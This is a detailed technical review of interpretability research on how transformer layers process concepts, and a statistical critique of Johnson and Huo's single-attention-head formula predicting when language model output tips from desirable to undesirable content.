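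Csordás and colleagues looked more closely at what each half of a network does, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They first measured the size of each layer's addition relative to the vector it adds to. This ratio fell sharply around the middle layers, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few. A small addition can still matter, so they also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the additions of later layers and the final prediction.

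Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but changed the prediction of the current token about as much. Csordás and colleagues infer that the upper layers make small adjustments to that prediction and don't build on one another much.

The researchers also skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no influence on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

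This last result matters for the effective head, which is meant to describe how earlier parts of a conversation influence the next output. In Llama 3.1 70B, that influence seems to pass mostly through the first half of the layers, but Johnson and Huo's head compares vectors from the penultimate layer. Those vectors still contain whatever the first half added, so comparing them could predict the output correctly while placing the interaction between tokens in the wrong layer. This evidence is limited, because most of these measurements used only ten school math problems and no conversations.

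Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems use more layers. Questions that chain several facts together did not shift computation to later layers. This is hard to reconcile with the intermediate "Texas" step that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, unless such steps happen at a fixed depth regardless of the chain's length.

They then trained linear maps from each layer of a smaller Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar steps over more layers. This partly supports coarse-graining, because neighboring layers may each do a small part of the same job. Merging them would produce a shallower network whose early and late layers still do different things.

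### The outsized effect of the first layer

The first attention layer is the most important if importance means damage after removal, whereas Johnson and Huo emphasize a layer at the opposite end of the network. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) removed the attention heads from one layer of GPT-2 at a time and measured perplexity on four collections of text. Perplexity rises when a model gives the actual next tokens a lower probability. It rose far more when they removed attention from the first layer than from any later layer. The final prediction was also most sensitive to small changes in the first layer's attention output.

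Kim and colleagues then built a network in which every later feed-forward block receives the first layer's attention output directly, instead of its own layer's. It trained faster than a standard GPT-2 design and predicted text slightly better, so the first layer's signal is useful throughout the later layers.

Removing the first layer disturbs every later layer, whatever the first layer contains, because they were all trained on inputs that include its output. The effect of removing it therefore doesn't show that it processes concepts. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the first layer mostly adds new directions to the residual stream, and they think it gathers information from neighboring tokens. A model needs this information to recognize "Eiffel Tower" as a name, but gathering it is more a preparation for processing concepts than an example of it. Similarly, the last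 layers may be irreplaceable in Lad's result only because they put the vector into the form that the unembedding needs.

### Early guesses and late choices

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracks the leading prediction from layer to layer in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and in three models with 32. It uses the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with an extra linear step for each layer, trained to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

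After layer 1 of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the". By the final layer, only about a third were. Roughly 80% of the common tokens ranked first after layer 1 had lost that rank by the end. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine" because the network first guesses from general word frequencies, then replaces those guesses as it processes the context.

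The early guesses may come from the readout rather than the network. A readout that has to match the final prediction but receives almost no information about it will do best by predicting common tokens, whatever the layer is doing. Gupta and colleagues tested the lens further, however, and maintain that the guesses reflect what early layers contain. Gurnee and colleagues raise a separate objection, that the lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the eventual output too early.

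The same paper has stronger evidence about multiple-choice questions. In the first half of the network, the permitted answers (A, B, C and D for MMLU) rose to the top of the ranking. In the second half, their order changed until one ranked first. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this division by patching, without using the lens. They copied a vector from a sentiment question, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into a run on an MMLU question. When they did this in an early layer of Pythia 6.9B, the model still answered with a letter. When they did it at or after a transition point, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

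Qian and Scherrer's reading test seems to disagree, because vectors from the middle of the network already carried the right answer. The two results fit together if the middle layers contain the information that decides the answer and the later layers turn it into a preference for one letter. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is only plausible.

The layer at which a prediction settles depends on the token, so the number of layers that matter changes from word to word within a reply. Articles, prepositions and punctuation reached the top of the ranking earlier than nouns and verbs. In multi-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers and the others needed far fewer.

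The sentiment task result supports Johnson and Huo more than any other in this group. On average, Pythia 6.9B ranked "positive" above "negative" until the last of its 32 layers, whatever the right answer was. Their model describes something close to this choice between two opposed outputs, and here the final layer settled it. But the evidence comes from the tuned lens, and a fixed preference for one label until the last layer may be specific to this model.

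### What remains of "final layers"

Whether concepts are "mostly" processed in the final layers depends on which of the four kinds of work the sentence refers to.

| Kind of work | Where the experiments place it | Does "final layers" hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a concept in usable form | Best around the middle; from about 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude | No, though late layers still contain much of it |
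| Building it from the context | Mostly the first half; content available by layers 14 to 19 of 32 to 34 | No |
| Choosing between candidate answers | Roughly the second half | Only if "final" means half the network |
| Turning it into a word | Layers 71 to 80 of 80 in Llama 2 70B; above 92% in Claude | Yes |

The second row is the least certain because patching shows when content becomes available and skipping a layer shows what depends on that layer, but neither method directly shows a concept being assembled. The last row is well supported, but it is nearly true by definition, since some layer has to produce the word and only the last layers feed the unembedding.

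Johnson and Huo take their vectors from the penultimate layer, a choice that needs a separate justification. The two works cited for this choice are older than all these experiments. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh compared GPT-2, BERT and an earlier model called ELMo, and found that the vectors for a given word differ more between contexts in the upper layers. In 2020, Anna Rogers and colleagues surveyed research on BERT, which located grammatical structure mainly in the middle layers and found the final layers most specialized for the training task.

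These are good reasons to prefer a high layer to a low one when context matters, and to avoid the last layer. They don't show that the penultimate layer is where a network distinguishes desirable content from undesirable, and neither work examined that distinction.

This matters more in networks with more layers. In a 12-layer model, the penultimate layer is at 92% of the depth, which is where Claude shifts from representing abstract content to representing the next word. In an 80-layer model it is at 99%, far inside the range that encodes the next word. A difference between averages at that depth may separate the words "Round" and "Flat" more than the ideas behind them. This could even help predict the next word, but the vectors would then mostly reflect a choice that earlier layers had already prepared.

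## The one-head model of when output turns from good to bad

Johnson and Huo developed their formula, which uses these penultimate-layer vectors, in stages. In *Capturing AI's Attention* (2025), Huo and Johnson worked out which word a single head would choose after the prompt "THEY ARE", using one vector, GOOD, for all the acceptable words and another, EVIL, for all the harmful ones. Their Jekyll-and-Hyde paper, from the same month, added a formula for the number of good outputs before the first bad one. AIP Advances and PNAS Nexus published papers on the single head in 2026.

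### Why the two physicists start from one head

Commercial language models differ in their number of layers, training data, developers and safeguards, yet the output of all of them sometimes turns from good to bad partway through a reply. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, argue that the cause should therefore be something the models share, and they choose the attention head, which they call the "atom" of these systems. Physicists similarly explain a solid's transparency by how its atoms respond to light. But the models also share feed-forward blocks, residual streams and training on human text, so their common behavior gives reason to look for a common cause but doesn't single out attention.

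Johnson and Huo also expect a whole layer to act somewhat like a single head, because the heads within it work independently and in parallel. But these heads can attend to different tokens and copy different information, so their sum is usually not something one head could produce. The argument also doesn't cover composition between layers.

Huo and Johnson also compare the full GPT-2 with a version without feed-forward blocks and a version with only attention. All three end up repeating themselves, at different points and with different words. Huo and Johnson conclude that attention is enough to cause tipping, and that the other parts can change its timing and wording without removing it. The comparison shows that attention alone can make a network repeat itself. It is weaker evidence about a change from "Round" to "Flat", and a network that has lost blocks it was trained with may repeat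 itself for reasons that don't apply to the intact one.

Johnson and Huo's view of the many layers has changed. In April 2025, they compared linked heads to a chain of people who are all dragged over a cliff when one falls. Later that year they wrote that, as vectors pass through the layers, some sets become less like the tipping case and others become more like it, so the whole network is only "very crudely similar" to one head. In a ten-layer simulation, the vectors for the prompt, the good content and the bad content moved closer together, while those for unrelated content moved away.

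In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, Johnson and Huo (2026) make the stronger claim that the layers amplify the one-head mechanism. In open-weight models, they found that the gap between the competing dot products grew by a factor of up to 617 from the first layer to the penultimate one. Some of this growth could come from longer vectors. If every vector became 25 times as long without changing direction, the gap would become 625 times as large. Johnson and Huo also say that successive layers build the arrangement of vectors that the formula requires.

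Johnson and Huo's name for the merged layers comes from atomic physics, where a "dressed atom" is an atom and the light around it treated as one object with shifted energy levels. Similarly, the effective head is a simple head whose vectors include the influence of the rest of the network. Physicists can calculate the shifted levels from the properties of the atom and the light. Johnson and Huo give algebra for merging the layers, but to apply the formula to a real model, they run the model and measure the vectors.

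### Deriving the tipping point

The derivation simplifies the head in several ways:

- The query, key and value matrices are identity matrices, which leave every vector unchanged, so the head compares the vectors directly.
- There is no feed-forward block, layer normalization or encoding of position.
- The head's output replaces the last token's vector instead of being added to it.
- The choice is greedy, meaning that the candidate with the highest score always comes next.

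Suppose the prompt is A and the head has already produced $n$ copies of B. The last symbol is B, so B is the query. Its dot product with the prompt is $A\cdot B$, and its dot product with each of the copies, including itself, is $B\cdot B$. The softmax turns these scores into a weight for A and a combined weight for all the copies of B:

$$w_A = \frac{e^{A\cdot B}}{e^{A\cdot B}+n\,e^{B\cdot B}}, \qquad w_B = \frac{n\,e^{B\cdot B}}{e^{A\cdot B}+n\,e^{B\cdot B}}$$

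The weighted average of the vectors is the context vector, which Johnson and Huo compare to a compass needle:

$$c_n = w_A A + w_B B$$

Before the first output, the conversation contains only A, so $c_0 = A$. At each step, the head picks whichever candidate has the largest dot product with the context vector. D therefore beats B when $c_n\cdot D > c_n\cdot B$. Substituting the weights and cancelling their common denominator gives

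$$n\,e^{B\cdot B}\,(B\cdot D - B\cdot B) \;>\; e^{A\cdot B}\,(A\cdot B - A\cdot D)$$

The right side is the prompt's pull towards B, which stays the same throughout the reply. The left side is the pull towards D, which grows by an equal amount with every B. They are equal at

$$n_c = \frac{A\cdot B - A\cdot D}{B\cdot D - B\cdot B}\; e^{A\cdot B - B\cdot B}$$

Since the number of outputs has to be whole, the tipping point $n^*$ is $n_c$ rounded up.

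Repeating good content (B) helps bad content (D) win only if $B\cdot D$ is larger than $B\cdot B$, which means that D extends further in B's direction than B itself does. As the context vector turns towards B, its dot product with D then grows faster than its dot product with B. If B and D had equal lengths, $B\cdot D$ could never exceed $B\cdot B$, and this kind of delayed tipping would be impossible. The one-head account therefore depends on differences in vector length, so Johnson and Huo use raw dot products instead of cosines in their predictions.

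In the physicists' terms, each vector is a spin, like a small magnet, and two spins have an energy equal to minus their dot product. The softmax is the standard formula for how often a system at a fixed temperature is in each of its states, and the context vector is an average magnetization. The most likely output has the lowest energy. The correspondence is exact for the simplified head and gives the same value of $n^*$ as the derivation above.

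### Immediate, delayed or never

For a prompt that consists only of A, comparing two pairs of dot products is enough to predict which of three things will happen.

| Prompt's preference | Effect of repeating B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $A\cdot D > A\cdot B$ | Doesn't matter | D from the start, so $n^*=0$ |
| $A\cdot B > A\cdot D$ | $B\cdot D > B\cdot B$ | $n^*$ copies of B, then D |
| $A\cdot B > A\cdot D$ | $B\cdot D < B\cdot B$ | B indefinitely |

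The sign of $n_c$ alone can't separate these cases. It is negative when the prompt and repetition both favor D, so the output is bad from the start, but also when they both favor B, so the output never becomes bad. We therefore have to make the two comparisons before using the formula.

A delayed tip is also harmless if $n^*$ is larger than the number of outputs the model will ever produce. Johnson and Huo suggest arranging this by training the model so that the dot products are favorable, or by adding suitable content to the conversation. They accept that safety training can move B and D far enough apart to make B permanent for a given topic. But it can't remove the competition, so they think a new topic or a hostile prompt could start the tipping again.

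### A worked example

Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with vectors of three numbers:

$$A=(0.383,-0.321,0), \quad B=(0.820,0,0), \quad D=(0.866,0.500,0)$$

The dot products with the prompt are $A\cdot B = 0.314$ and $A\cdot D = 0.171$, so the first output is B. The other two are $B\cdot B = 0.672$ and $B\cdot D = 0.710$, so repeating B favors D and tipping will be delayed. The crossing is at

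$$n_c = \frac{0.1429}{0.0377}\times e^{-0.358} = 3.79 \times 0.699 \approx 2.65$$

This rounds up to three. Following the head one output at a time gives the same answer.

| B outputs so far | Weight on A | $c\cdot B$ | $c\cdot D$ | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.314 | 0.171 | B |
| 1 | 0.411 | 0.525 | 0.488 | B |
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.580 | 0.571 | B |
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.605 | 0.608 | D |

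After that the head keeps outputting D, because $D\cdot D$ (1.000) is larger than $D\cdot B$ (0.710). The full sequence is ABBBDDD and so on.

In the Jekyll-and-Hyde paper, Johnson and Huo attribute the change to attention that spreads ever thinner over the growing text until it suddenly snaps. The second column shows the thinning, with the prompt's share falling from 1 to 0.189. But the two dot products inside the head approach each other gradually, with no snap, until one exceeds the other by 0.004. The output changes abruptly only because greedy selection takes the higher score, however small the difference.

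With these vectors, a head that chose at random according to the softmax of the two scores would show almost no tip. Choosing between B and D, it would pick D 46% of the time for the first output and 50% for the fourth. Johnson and Huo say that randomness only broadens the transition, and they keep the decoding temperature, which controls this randomness, smaller than the gaps between scores. Longer vectors would make the gaps larger and the change easier to see.

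The prediction of three matches a simulation of the head, as does a prediction of ten in an example from the Jekyll-and-Hyde paper. Both matches are guaranteed because the formula is an exact rearrangement of the head's rule. They verify the algebra but are not evidence about real language models, which need separate tests.

### Three outputs or four

Standard attention heads divide their dot products by the square root of the vector length before the softmax, and the calculation above did not. Here the vectors have three numbers, so the exponent changes from $-0.358$ to $-0.358/\sqrt3 = -0.207$, and

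$$n_c = 3.79 \times e^{-0.207} \approx 3.08$$

Huo and Johnson give 3.080 for an example in the supplement to their July 2026 paper, and call it very close to the three B outputs they observed. But the rule from the derivation rounds this up to four. After three outputs the scaled head still prefers B, by 0.0008, so it produces a fourth before it switches to D. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give three, which is correct for the unscaled head but not for the scaled one.

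Johnson and Huo wrote in 2025 that this scaling doesn't change their conclusions. The output does still tip after a delay, but the count can change. In this example, dividing the exponent by anything from about 0.57 to 1.53 gives a count of three, and a larger divisor gives four. The count never exceeds four, because the exponential factor can't exceed 1 when $A\cdot B$ is less than $B\cdot B$. Johnson and Huo later counted errors of one output either way as within the expected accuracy.

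Small changes in the vectors matter more, because the denominator, 0.0377, is the difference between two much larger numbers. Lowering the first entry of D from 0.866 to 0.84, a change of 3%, raises $n^*$ from three to seven. If that entry is below 0.82, the output never tips. Tripling the length of all three vectors would make every dot product nine times as large, so $n_c$ would fall to 0.15 and the output would tip after a single B.

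Adding the head's output to the last token's vector, as a real transformer does, also changes the answer. After the first B, that vector is B, which favors D by 0.0377. The head's output favors B by 0.0366, so the sum slightly favors D and the output tips after one B instead of three. All these versions predict a delay, but the formula's exact count deserves little confidence unless the modeler can justify the scaling, the vectors and the omission of the residual stream.

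The identity matrices are harder to assess. Johnson and Huo point out that their vectors can represent tokens already transformed by the query and key matrices. But with only one vector per token, A's score for attending to B always equals B's score for attending to A, which learned matrices don't guarantee. Johnson and Huo report that tipping still occurs with other matrices, which supports the general effect, although $n^*$ would then need a different formula.

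### Adding other content to the prompt

A longer prompt changes only the numerator of the formula. Every vector $P_i$ in the prompt adds its own preference between B and D, weighted by how strongly B attends to it:

$$n_c = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

$T_{\text{eff}}$ is the scaling of the dot products. It is 1 in the unscaled example and 8 for heads like those in GPT-2. A copy of B in the prompt lowers $n_c$ by exactly one, as if the model had already produced one of its good outputs.

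In the first example, Johnson and Huo also define unrelated content, $C=(0,0,0.5)$, which is perpendicular to both B and D. For the prompt ACCA they report a tipping point of six. The two copies of C don't affect that number, because the attention they receive lowers the scores of B and D in the same proportion. The increase comes entirely from the second A, which doubles $n_c$ from 2.65 to 5.29.

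Johnson and Huo use a second set of vectors, $A=(0.4,-0.3)$, $B=(0.8,0)$ and $D=(0.9,0.5)$, to show how C can steer the output. The table gives the results without scaling, when B and D are the only possible outputs.

| Prompt | C | $n_c$ | B outputs before D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.998 | 1 |
| AA | None | 1.997 | 2 |
| ACCA | (0.2, 0.2), leaning towards D | 0.14 | 1 |
| ACCA | (−0.2, −0.2), leaning away from D | 3.34 | 4 |

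The last two rows should be compared with AA, since both prompts contain A twice. Content that leans towards D moves the tip from two outputs to one, and content that leans away from it delays the tip to four. With a divisor of 8 instead of 1, the prompt in the third row would produce D immediately.

The last row also shows a limit of comparing only two candidates. If the head can output A as well, A wins at first with this C, and the head produces two more copies of A, then six of B, then D. Johnson and Huo describe such double tipping for a similar C and apply the formula first to A and B, then to B and D. A modeler therefore has to know which candidates are competing before using the formula.

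Johnson and Huo have applied this part of the theory to the question of whether people should be polite to chatbots. They argue that words such as "please" are roughly perpendicular to the substance of an answer, so they hardly change $n^*$. But their later 2025 paper gives politeness as an example of content that lies in the same plane as B and D, where it can create an additional tip. The formula allows either outcome, and deciding between them would require measuring the vectors.

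The sum also doesn't depend on the order of the prompt. ACCA and CACA have the same value of $n_c$ and, since both end in A, the same first output. But Johnson and Huo show GPT-2 conversations in which the order of earlier topics changes the answer to a later question. The effective head can reproduce this only if the vectors differ between the two orders, which may well be true of vectors measured in the penultimate layer.

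### Two kinds of coarse-graining

The formula makes two simplifications, and either could be sound even if the other is not. It replaces the network with a single head, and it replaces words with groups of phrases or sentences.

The one-head model keeps individual tokens but removes most of the machinery that processes them. It has one attention pattern instead of many heads with different patterns, and the layers' influence enters through the vectors and, in the derivation, through $T_{\text{eff}}$. In their July 2026 paper, Huo and Johnson obtain the one-head formula as the special case of a single layer with no residual stream. They note that legal commentators and other physicists have taken it up despite its "massive over-simplifications". In PNAS Nexus they likened it to a paper plane, which can't capture all the details of modern aviation. A paper plane still shows how wings produce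 lift, and the one-head model shows how a run of good output could end without new input from the user, though it can't establish that output from real networks turns bad for that reason.

The second simplification is to use one vector for many words. The version with GOOD and EVIL already did this, and Huo and Johnson called it a very crude picture of a large model. By 2026, A, B, C and D stood for whatever concept a piece of text conveys, with minor words such as "the" absorbed into the phrases around them. Johnson and Huo had Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude sort each token of the output into these groups, and all three gave the same sequences as the researchers' own labels. This agreement shows that readers can apply the categories consistently, but not whether the network's vectors form the same groups.

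To get a vector for a sentence, the two physicists average the penultimate-layer vectors of its tokens. Huo and Johnson explain why this might preserve the difference that matters. "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat" have most of their words in common. If $b$ and $d$ are what the shared wording adds to the two sentence vectors, the direction between them is

$$D_{\text{sent}} - B_{\text{sent}} = (D - B) + (d - b)$$

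and $d-b$ is small when the wording contributes nearly the same to both. "The Earth is not flat" breaks this assumption. It contains the word "flat", so its average may be close to D, but it means the same as B. The only two cases in which their token-level and sentence-level measures disagreed involved negations of this kind.

Moving from words to sentences also changes the meaning of $n^*$. The derivation treats B as one item that the head attends to once, but a real head attends to every token of a sentence. Suppose that in the worked example the prompt had four tokens, each B sentence had eight, and every token had its sentence's vector. Each B sentence would then count eight times and the prompt four times, halving $n_c$ from 2.65 to 1.32. With the same vectors, the output would tip after two B sentences, instead of the three B symbols needed when each symbol is a single token.

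## Tests of the one-head model on real networks

Simulating a single head can only confirm the algebra, so the physicists Johnson and Huo also compared their formula with trained models. In February 2026, they reported a test on six small models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI. Each model answered three loaded questions: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?". A fourth question, "What is the capital of France?", was a control and didn't count towards the score.

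For each of the 18 scored cases, the formula predicted whether undesirable content (D) would come first ("immediate") or after at least one desirable output (B) ("delayed"). The prediction was right in 16 cases, or 89%. But 13 of the 18 cases were immediate, so always guessing "immediate" would have scored 72%.

### What goes into a prediction

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, describe the procedure:

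1. They measure B and D in the penultimate layer, as averages over six phrases each.
2. The model generates one token of its reply. They run the prompt and this token through the network and average the penultimate-layer vectors, which gives the state of the conversation, C.
3. If $C\cdot D$ is at least as large as $C\cdot B$, they predict an immediate tip. Otherwise, they put C into the formula and round the result up.

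The tests use the same phrases for every model and fit no parameters, so the formula could not have been tuned to each network. But before the formula applies, the network runs all its layers to generate the first token of the reply, then all but the last to supply C. The prediction also uses that first token, which is part of the reply it is meant to forecast. "Is the Earth flat?" has five tokens, so the first token of the reply makes up a sixth of the average.

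First-layer vectors failed, and Johnson and Huo reasonably take this as evidence that the formula depends on meanings the network has learned. The success of the penultimate-layer vectors is less remarkable, because only one more layer and a linear readout separate them from the output. Any method that compares such vectors with B and D might do well.

### Why the score doesn't test attention

As in the derivation, the timing class depends only on the signs of the basin gap $x = C\cdot(D-B)$, which is positive when the current state favors D, and of $B\cdot(D-B)$, which is positive when repeating B favors D. The formula's exponential factor, which comes from the attention weights, is always positive, so it can't change the class. Replacing it with 1 would give the same 16 correct answers. The test therefore checks how the vectors are arranged, but not whether attention causes the tip in the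 way the one-head model describes.

Comparing the predicted and observed numbers of B outputs would test the exponential factor, but the predicted number is hard to calculate for a real network. Johnson and Huo say that dot products of vectors with 768 numbers, the length in GPT-2 small, are typically between 100,000 and a million. If two dot products near 100,000 differ by 1%, the difference is about 1,000. Dividing by 8, the usual scaling in GPT-2, gives 125, and $e^{125}$ is about $10^{54}$. Depending on the sign of the exponent, the formula would typically predict either a tip after one B or a delay longer than any possible reply.

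Johnson and Huo avoided this problem in the February paper by calculating the count from cosines. The exponential factor then changes the result by less than 1%. But a delayed tip to D requires differences in vector length, which cosines remove.

In GPT-2's answer to "Are vaccines dangerous?", the gap favored D, which by the derivation means an immediate tip, but Johnson and Huo report a predicted delay of four outputs. The formula gives a positive number here only because its numerator and denominator are both negative. In the derivation, that number is how many copies of B the conversation would need before B overtook D. GPT-2 did produce safe content before harmful content, so the reported prediction matched the output, but it doesn't follow from the one-head model.

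For "Is the Earth flat?", the predicted count was one and the observed count was zero. Johnson and Huo call the two counts consistent because the confidence interval included zero.

### Whether the observation is independent of the prediction

A test is informative only if the prediction could have been wrong. Huo and Johnson say that the observed classes "use the token-level hidden-state first hit", which appears to mean the first generated token at which the network's internal state is on D's side of the boundary. The prediction is "immediate" if the state after one generated token is on D's side. If the observation and the prediction use the same averaged vector, every case observed as immediate must also have been predicted to be immediate.

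On that reading, 13 of the 16 agreements are automatic. The formula could have been wrong only in the five delayed cases, and it was right in three of them. If the observation used a different vector, such as that of the last token alone, the immediate cases would also test the formula, though they would still compare closely related measurements of the same network.

The sentence-level check is more independent because it classifies the generated text by meaning, without using the vectors. According to Johnson and Huo, it agreed with the vector-based "D first" calls in 16 of 18 cases (95% confidence interval 67% to 97%). The formula had the same score, but that is a separate result. The two disagreements, both over negated sentences, were presumably false alarms from the vectors, because the check found no D-first reply that the vectors had missed.

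This is the test's best evidence that the vectors capture something about meaning. If the vectors predicted D first in the 13 immediate cases and two of those predictions were false alarms, only 11 of the 18 replies began with undesirable content. Always guessing "immediate" would then have been right 61% of the time. If the cases were independent, a method with that success rate would get 16 or more of 18 right only about 1% of the time. However, the result supports only the sign of the gap, which a simple linear classifier could also use.

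### How surprising 16 of 18 is

Suppose a method had the same 13-in-18 chance of being right in every case. The probability that it would get at least 16 right is

$$P(X\ge 16)=\sum_{k=16}^{18}\binom{18}{k}\left(\tfrac{13}{18}\right)^k\left(\tfrac{5}{18}\right)^{18-k}\approx 0.09$$

A method no better than always guessing "immediate" would therefore do this well about one time in eleven. Most cases belong to one class, so a 50% success rate is the wrong baseline. Using it would lower the probability to about 0.0007 and make the result look much more impressive.

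The two methods can also be compared on only the cases where their predictions differ. If the formula got all 13 immediate cases right, it differed from the constant guess in three cases and was right in all three. Coin flips would get all three right one time in eight.

Both calculations wrongly treat the 18 cases as independent. The cases come from only three questions, and models from the same organization share training data. The February paper's measurements show how similar the models were. The table gives the gap for the prompt alone, as a fraction of the largest dot product measured for that prompt and model.

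| Question | Models in which the gap favored D | Range of the scaled gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | 6 of 6 | 0.017 to 0.031 |
| Are vaccines dangerous? | 6 of 6 | 0.010 to 0.040 |
| Is it fun to hurt people? | 3 of 6 | −0.006 to 0.020 |
| What is the capital of France? | No consistent sign | −0.005 to 0.011 |

For the first two questions, all six models gave the same sign, so testing another model added little new information. If $m$ models answer each question and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two models' results on the same question, $n$ cases are worth about

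$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 18 cases, six models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about five cases. Nobody has published the actual correlation, but even a moderate one would make it difficult to distinguish the formula from a constant guess.

Johnson and Huo acknowledge part of this problem. When they resampled the six phrases for each category, most confidence intervals for the gap included zero, so they based their statistical case on agreement across models. The gap had the same sign in all six models, which has a two-sided probability of 0.031 if the models are independent and 0.25 if only the three organizations are. They also say that the supplement to their July paper discusses the unequal classes and the dependence between cases.

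### The extension to Pythia-12B

Johnson and Huo later added Pythia-12B, a 36-layer model with about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. With the same questions and phrases, the score rose to 19 of 21. If the earlier results stayed the same, all three new cases were right. This is evidence that the vectors can be measured the same way in a much larger network.

Johnson and Huo report a probability of 0.00011 of getting at least 19 of 21 cases right with a 50% success rate. Always guessing "immediate" would have gotten between 13 and 16 right, depending on how many of the new cases were immediate. With that success rate instead of 50%, the probability is between about 0.004 and 0.09. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent.

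They also report that leaving out two cases close to the boundary between B and D raises the six-model score from 16 of 18 to 15 of 16, and the seven-model score to 18 of 19. It makes sense to treat predictions near a boundary as uncertain, but a warning system would have to handle those cases too, and the scores without them don't show how often it would give no clear answer.

### A search for one predictive head

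In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025), later published in Physical Review E, Bhattacharjee and Lee examined the real heads of GPT-2 small instead of an imagined effective head. The "spin bath" is Huo and Johnson's comparison of a head's input tokens to interacting magnets. Bhattacharjee and Lee tested whether the equations behind this comparison, applied to one trained head, could predict GPT-2's choice between two words.

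The researchers wrote 20 short prompts and chose a right and a wrong continuation for each. After "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Germany is", for example, the right word was "Berlin" and the wrong one was "Rome". For each of the 144 heads, they calculated which word the head's output would favor:

$$\Delta L_{\text{theory}}=\Big(W_O\sum_j \alpha_j W_V e_j\Big)\cdot(S_{\text{good}}-S_{\text{bad}})$$

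Here $e_j$ is the token vector for word $j$ of the prompt, $\alpha_j$ is the attention that the last token pays to it, and $S_{\text{good}}$ and $S_{\text{bad}}$ are the token vectors of the two continuations. The researchers then measured how well each head's values correlated with GPT-2's logit differences across the 20 prompts.

They calculated every head's output from the starting token vectors, even for heads in later layers. In the network, a head in layer 10 receives vectors that earlier layers have changed, so its actual output can differ greatly from the calculated one. Johnson and Huo's tests have the opposite limitation, because they use vectors that almost every layer has already changed.

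The strongest correlation, about −0.70, came from head 5 in layer 3 (the fourth of 12 layers, since the paper counts from 0). The squared correlation was 0.478, and Bhattacharjee and Lee conclude that this one head accounts for about 48% of the variation in GPT-2's preferences on these prompts.

With only 20 prompts, some of the 144 heads will correlate with the output by chance. For a single head chosen in advance, a correlation this strong would have a probability of about 0.0007. For the best of 144 independent heads, the probability is

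$$1-(1-0.0007)^{144}\approx 0.10$$

If the heads' predictions had no real relationship to the logit differences, the strongest correlation among 144 heads would still typically be about 0.60, positive or negative. To pass a 5% test with the standard correction for 144 attempts, the correlation would need to be about 0.72, just above the observed one. This correction may be too strict because the heads' predictions are related to one another. A better method would shuffle the logit differences among the prompts many times and record the strongest correlation each time. Choosing the best head also exaggerates its strength, so the 48% would probably be lower on new prompts.

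The correlation is also negative, and it should be positive if the head's preference were a model of GPT-2's choice. Bhattacharjee and Lee interpret the head as an antagonist that pushes against the right answer when the rest of the network favors it. On the question about Germany, they find that the head's internal vectors favor "Berlin" but its output matrix reverses this preference. Such heads may exist, but a head that predicts the output by opposing it can't stand in for the whole network.

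The researchers then switched off heads on one prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". GPT-2 wrongly gave "omnivores" a higher logit than "herbivores", with a logit difference of −0.85.

| Head switched off | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.85 | |
| Layer 3, head 5 | −0.88 | −0.03 |
| Layer 0, head 0 (control) | −1.72 | −0.87 |

The control head, whose correlation with the output was low, had an effect about 29 times as large. Part of the reason may be that it is in the first layer, where a change affects every later layer. One prompt can't establish how important either head is in general, but this result shows that correlation and causal influence can be very different. It gives little support to the abstract's claim that suppressing the best-aligned heads confirms a causal link.

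Bhattacharjee and Lee interpret these results more cautiously. They conclude that the model's behavior comes from many heads that cooperate with or oppose one another depending on the context, rather than from single components. This counts against using one real head to summarize GPT-2. It doesn't directly refute Johnson and Huo, whose effective head doesn't correspond to any particular head. But the study doesn't support the effective head either, although Huo and Johnson cite it as independent work that has taken up the one-head model.

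### A full block with almost identical heads

In the May 2026 paper, Johnson and Huo also tested whether the one-head result holds in a complete transformer block. Their artificial block had ten heads, normalization, residual connections and a feed-forward block. They ran it with 50 sets of random weights, each time starting with A and letting it produce up to 12 outputs.

All 50 runs produced D. It first appeared at step 5 in 40 of them and at step 5.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The bare head produces its first D at step 4, after three copies of B. Johnson and Huo conclude that a full block and a bare head are practically equivalent to within about one step.

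The ten heads had random weights but were nearly identical. The researchers copied a vector of three numbers ten times and gave each head one copy. Each head's query, key and value matrices selected its copy and added a little random noise. Based on the published settings, the noise in each query, key or value was typically about 5% as long as the signal. The output matrix was also close to the identity matrix. Without the noise, the ten heads would all have the same attention pattern and act as one head.

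The feed-forward block was also weak. A rough calculation from the same settings gives an output vector less than 1% as long as the attention output, so the block could hardly change the result. In a trained network, by contrast, removing the early feed-forward blocks can destroy factual recall.

Most of the one-step delay comes from the normalization and the residual connection, not the random weights. With the vectors from the worked example, a noise-free version of the block produces four copies of B and then D at step 5. Johnson and Huo found that adding only the residual connection moved the tip to step 2, and that normalization largely cancelled this change. One reason is that normalization makes the attention output several times longer than the vector carried by the residual connection, so the residual vector has less influence on the choice.

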